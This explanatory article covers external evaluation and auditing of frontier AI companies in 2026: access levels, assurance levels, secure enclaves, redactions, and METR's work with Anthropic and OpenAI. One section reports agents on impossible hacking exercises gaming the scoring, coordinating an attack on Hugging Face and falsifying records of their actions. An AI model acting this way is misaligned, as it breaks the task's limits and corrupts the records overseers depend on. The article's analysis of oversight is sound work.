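Outside evaluators usually work with black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought added. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes a middle level, grey-box access, which shows the evaluator some of a model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Developers tend to say little about how they trained and safeguarded a model, and evaluators often can't check what they do say.

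Evaluators also get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator that turns down a four-day test gets no early access, while the company can still release the model on schedule.

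Evaluators' rights to publish vary as much as their access does. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator. Those in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which adds employee-like access, except to customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the missing information.

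### What black-box testing can miss

Suppose an evaluator asks a public chatbot how to make a virus more contagious, and the chatbot refuses. The model may be unable to answer, or its safeguards may be blocking an answer it could give. The evaluator needs to find out which, because a criminal might get around the safeguards. The developer can settle this by supplying a version without safeguards, which the evaluator can test without seeing the model's internals.

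Rare failures are harder to find. If a pharmacy chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. A service that gave a million answers a day would give about 100 dangerous ones daily. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability that the model writes "500" instead of "50" without waiting for the mistake to appear. This only works for mistakes the evaluator thinks to look for.

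White-box access also lets an evaluator use the model's internal activity to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, or train a copy further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The evaluator can also look for signs that the model has detected a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators with more context and time can rerun a test that gave a suspicious result before reporting it.

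But even unlimited access to one model reveals nothing about the company's other models, or about whether its staff follow their own safety rules.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. An outsider can use next-word probabilities to work out some details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator that works with several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Evaluators also need to stop the developer from training its next model on the questions they send.

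Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study the other company's confidential records while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI evaluators can likewise work on company premises with company devices. A developer can also build an interface that runs certain calculations on a model's internals without letting anyone copy the weights. To protect the evaluator, Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep test questions or train on them. Evaluators can check this by planting distinctive text among the questions. If a later model can complete that text, the developer probably trained it on the test.

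Testing a model in a secure enclave, a sealed area inside a processor, depends less on promises. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. The processor decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the results the two sides have agreed to share. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this method, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. It will have to become much more efficient before evaluators can use it on a leading model.

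### Four levels of assurance

A customer who reads that outsiders have checked a model may not know whether the check took three weeks or three years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss | Earliest date, as estimated in January 2026 |
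|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | One system, with black-box access, chains of thought and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
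| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model, and anything else that concerns them | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Cheating by a determined and well-funded company | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware | Late 2027 |

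At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, it could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above a certain size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both levels depend on heavy investment.

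The higher levels also widen the audit from one product to the whole company. An auditor who correctly assesses a company's best-known model can still misjudge the company, which may be using a riskier model internally. Staff might loosen a safety filter after the test. Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe when they work together, and a company may store its model weights carelessly even if its product is well protected.

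Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In February, Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, or about $1 million every 38 minutes. The fees are therefore unlikely to deter the largest developers, which probably worry more about delays and leaked secrets.

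To reach the top levels, auditors need a way to confirm that a company has shown them everything. One method is to account for its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 9 million chip-days over 90 days, and an auditor can verify how it used 94% of them. A secret training run on those chips could have used at most 540,000 chip-days. If the developer's latest model took 2 million, the auditor can rule out a hidden model trained on those chips with as much computing. The auditor could still have missed a smaller model, or one trained on rented chips it doesn't know about.

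Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on such methods. They also propose work on larger secure enclaves and on software that alerts auditors when a company changes a model. Some of their suggestions, such as bounties for employees who reveal that their company has hidden something, need no new technology.

### Who would ask for an audit

An employer whose hiring software discriminates may not know whether it will have to pay for the harm or whether the vendor, the model's developer or an insurer will. Brundage and colleagues argue that settling who pays would create demand for audits. A business that knows it will bear the loss has a financial reason to choose software built on an audited model, which gives the vendor a reason to ask the model's developer for an audit. The researchers therefore want governments to decide quickly whether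 insurers may exclude AI from their policies, since either decision would reduce the uncertainty.

This is plausible for losses that fall on the business, but it requires the employer to notice the risk, the vendor to care about losing the employer, and the developer to listen to the vendor. Federal contractors found it difficult to get developers to listen, even with the government's money behind them. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.

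Brundage and colleagues doubt that market incentives are enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not put business customers first or may not plan to sell anything for now. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, especially if profits are years away. Careful companies also put themselves at a disadvantage if they are the only ones paying for audits.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The rule would specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditor's qualifications. With such a rule, Ontario would not have had to rely on AI scribe vendors' signed statements about security, although an audit of the underlying frontier model would not have shown whether a scribe recorded the right drug. The rule would also not apply to developers that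 don't sell to governments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises, many of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they found they could leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the exercises' solutions. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then examined the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also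 researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records contained some falsified steps, though the investigators found only small experiments with falsification.

The corrected motive matters to anyone who relies on tests, because storing solutions more securely stops agents from stealing them but not from studying a scoring system to fool it.

Hugging Face could look for traces of the attack on its own servers, but the agents' messages and reasoning were on OpenAI's. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders could not have established how many agents took part, how they organised themselves or what they were trying to do. They could not have learned much by testing OpenAI's products either, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even a perfect audit of the public models would have missed it, which is the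 danger Brundage and colleagues had described in January.

OpenAI's cooperation had limits. The investigators had six days on its premises and seven agreed questions, and OpenAI set the range of dates they could investigate. They did not examine its safeguards, how training had led to the behaviour, or a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. They also could not run the research model. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in these transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

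The three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

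### What prompted the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip company NVIDIA then signed a document that President Trump presented after meeting them. The document included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and signalled that the government would not regulate the companies for now.

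The companies and evaluators still had to agree on what evaluators could publish. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day.

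Kalkar and colleagues attribute the September promises to mounting public and political pressure, and the circumstances support that explanation. Agents had broken out of tests at more than one company that summer. Reuters describes AI companies as presenting outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safe without slowing it down, an argument more useful for opposing regulation than for winning customers. Six companies, several of them rivals, also signed the same promise at once. If customers had been the main cause, the companies would probably have acted at different times, as each began to lose sales.

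The prospect of compulsory audits probably contributed, though no American law yet required an outside evaluation. Illinois had passed its audit requirement in July, and Congress was considering a stricter one. A company that expects them has reason to gain experience with evaluators early, and perhaps to influence the rules.

There is little public evidence that customers asked for any of this. Large customers may have asked privately, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, had investors to reassure. Some of the cooperation began before the pledges. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that METR's largest study of the company had started earlier in the year.

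### What METR found at Anthropic

In that study, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause.

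Outsiders could not have reached this result by testing Anthropic's products, because the acceleration depended partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw benchmark scores for three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

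METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither version of Anthropic's report was false, but only someone who read both could see how much doubt the public one left out.

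The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. This matters especially because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

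McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. That argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything important about its research, so someone without a commercial interest would have to judge each redaction. METR does this to some extent, since it has seen the evidence and can object in public.

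The study would have limited use for most buyers, who cannot judge from the speed of Anthropic's research how well Claude would do their work. The result is more useful to governments and investors, but neither had commissioned it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the first two authors listed on the 2025 paper that argued for keeping models' reasoning readable.

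OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

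Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information, and the rule may also have been too strict for people whose work involved an outside evaluator. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR. A company can reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may share. Anthropic says its employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on risk, except about the three excluded subjects. METR's proposal for private interviews would go further, because managers would not know who had said what.

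### Credibility on the company's terms

Kalkar and colleagues object that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. They fear that people will get used to evaluation on the companies' terms, and that evaluation will come to serve developers rather than the public. A company can invite an evaluator, mention the evaluation in its publicity and choose a different evaluator next time.

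METR says that while drafting the Hugging Face report, it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and argues that bringing in independent researchers early set a good precedent. NPR reports that some METR staff also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people who know enough to evaluate leading models have often worked with those who build them.

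METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because its criticism of Anthropic did not end their relationship. Besides saying that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, METR (2026) had found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. But one company's tolerance is weak evidence of how others would react.

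Whether an evaluation gives a company more credibility than it deserves depends largely on what the evaluator can publish. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have a serious fault and that evaluators find it in 40 of those 50. If evaluators publish freely, 60 developers get a clean report, and 10 of those 60, or 17%, have a fault. If developers secretly delete the findings, all 100 get a clean report, and 50% have a fault. A customer who believes that the evaluators published freely will put the risk at 17% when it is 50%.

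Letting evaluators disclose that a report contains redactions solves much of this problem. The 40 developers that deleted a fault from their reports now have those reports marked as redacted. If half of the other 60 remove trade secrets, 70 reports are marked, and 45 of those 70 developers, or 64%, have a fault. The 30 unmarked reports are as reliable as before. Developers that removed only trade secrets look worse than they should, unless the evaluator can also say which redactions were harmless.

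The terms for outside evaluators varied in 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could report important redactions. At Anthropic, METR can now also say whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic granted that right voluntarily, and no law requires it to offer the next evaluator the same terms.
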